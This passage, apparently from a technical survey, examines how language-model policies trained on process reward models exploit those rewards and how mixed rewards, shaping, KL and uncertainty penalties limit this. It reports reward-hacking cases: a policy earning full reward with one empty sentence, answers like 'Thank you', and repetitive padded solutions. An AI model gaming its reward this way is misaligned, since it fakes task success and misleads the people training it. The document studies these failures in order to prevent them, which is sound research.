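PRMs give a policy more frequent feedback but also more opportunities to exploit errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME exam, with PRM scores as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

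With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had a language model reword its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounts for 43% of the gain ($0.169/0.395$). The rest of the gain remained after rewording but came with almost no correct answers. These problems are very hard for such a small policy, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a stronger one would have learned.

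When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied the reward, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This PRM is built to detect mistakes, and the sentence contains none, so the score is arguably correct. The problem is that the absence of mistakes was the whole reward. An accurate uncertainty estimate would be low here, so penalising uncertainty would not prevent the failure.

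Training results also depend on how the step scores are combined. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual method, which credits each step with the sum of all later rewards, with one that uses their minimum. Suppose a PRM gives 0.5 to a harmless step and −1 to a wrong one. Twenty harmless steps and one wrong step add up to 9, so a model can offset the wrong step by adding harmless ones. The minimum stays at −1 however many it adds. In the experiments, training on sums collapsed at training step 25. Training on minimums produced a good policy, but at training step 270 the policy began to exploit the PRM with empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you."

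Other reward formulas can be exploited in different ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of a step's probability of being correct as a possible reward. This logarithm is never positive, so adding steps cannot raise the total reward, but a solution with no steps gets the highest possible total, zero.

### When a checkable answer supplies the reward

If a program can check the final answer, the PRM no longer has to define success and can just help distinguish between solutions. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a simple mixture for a solution with $M$ steps:

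$$r_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{\text{PRM}}(m) + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{correct}},$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If step scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is below 0.5, every solution with a right answer gets a higher reward than every solution with a wrong one, however badly the PRM errs.

This protection disappears when all the sampled solutions are wrong, which often happens on hard problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the correctness term because it is the same for every solution, so the PRM scores alone determine which wrong solutions training reinforces. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels $\lambda$ and gives the PRM scores as much effect as if they were the whole reward. A developer who wants to use PRM uncertainty in such training could start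 with these groups and ignore the step scores where the uncertainty is high.

Another option is potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in the PRM's score from one step to the next. Without discounting, the changes along a solution add up to the difference between its last and first scores. If the final score is fixed at the same value for every solution, all solutions to a question get the same total bonus, so an error in the PRM can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a version of this with GRPO, but it then subtracts an average from every step's reward, which makes the total depend on the number of steps, so the guarantee no longer holds.

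Cheng and colleagues found that even a few checkable answers help a lot. They gave the correct answer for only 800 of 8,000 training problems and otherwise relied on the PRM. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Checkable answers only | PRM only | PRM with 10% checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
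| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The mixture scores highest for all three models, and training with it was stable, whereas PRM-only training eventually failed. The lead in the last row depends heavily on AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points. The mixture scored 82.5% on that benchmark and both alternatives scored 60%. Without it, the averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run.

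Training can also fail when answers are checkable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, training collapsed within five updates, after the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. Neither the PRM nor the answer checker penalised the repetition.

According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), interest in process rewards declined once training on final answers alone worked well. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) offers a partial explanation for why it worked. When several sampled solutions share their opening steps, their average outcome already acts as a reward for those steps, much like a label from rollouts. A learned PRM therefore adds most when solutions rarely share opening steps or almost never succeed. Its errors also do the most damage in the second case.

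### The penalty against its alternatives

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Every large change to the policy | Errors close to the starting policy |
| Uncertainty penalty | Rewards on which the members disagree | Errors that the members share |
| Fresh labels | Errors on the answers the policy now writes | Faults in the labels themselves |
| Larger verifier | Errors from limited capacity | Faults in the labels themselves |

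A KL penalty takes almost no compute, but it penalizes real improvements and exploited errors alike. An uncertainty penalty lets the policy move far where the ensemble members agree. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, since training with the ensemble worked with one twentieth of the KL coefficient needed for a single reward model. An uncertainty penalty doesn't replace the KL penalty, which still limits how far the policy can move towards an error the members share.

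Fresh labels can correct shared errors because they show how people react to the answers the policy has learned to write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to simulate several rounds of labelling and retraining. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

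Collecting more labels of the same kind helps less and less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its fitted law depends on the number of comparisons $M$ through $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% as $M$ increases from 600 to 300,000.

Coste and colleagues found that using an ensemble added to the gains from a larger reward model or more data, even when the reward model was about as large as the policy. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining kept disagreeing about selected answers at every size they tested. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the comparison needs repeating at the scale of current verifiers.

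### The cost of excess caution

Suppose a policy finds a new and correct method. The verifier scores it 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and scores a familiar method 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the reward is the score minus one standard deviation, the familiar method gets 0.70 and the new one gets 0.65, so training makes the new method rarer. The policy then produces few examples of it to label, and the verifier stays uncertain about it.

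The lowest-score objective can be especially harmful because one member's mistaken low score is enough to reject a good answer. It also becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows, even though a larger ensemble contains more information. If the members' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest score is on average 0.12 below the mean with five members and 0.19 below it with twenty.

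Training can also use reward uncertainty to make a model's answers more diverse, rather than more cautious. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its answers over those that are best under some plausible reward function, in proportion to how plausible each function is. With noisy rewards, including rewards from several language-model judges, this method was more robust than using the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation. The method suits tasks with several acceptable answers better than tasks with one correct answer.

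On problems with checkable answers, a developer can directly measure how often an uncertainty penalty makes the ranking of answers worse. For each question, they can count the pairs in which the penalty moves a right answer below a wrong one, and the pairs in which it does the reverse. If the harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones, the penalty is too strong or the uncertainty estimate is poor. The developer needs to repeat the count during training, because a penalty that only adds noise at the start may become useful once the policy has changed.
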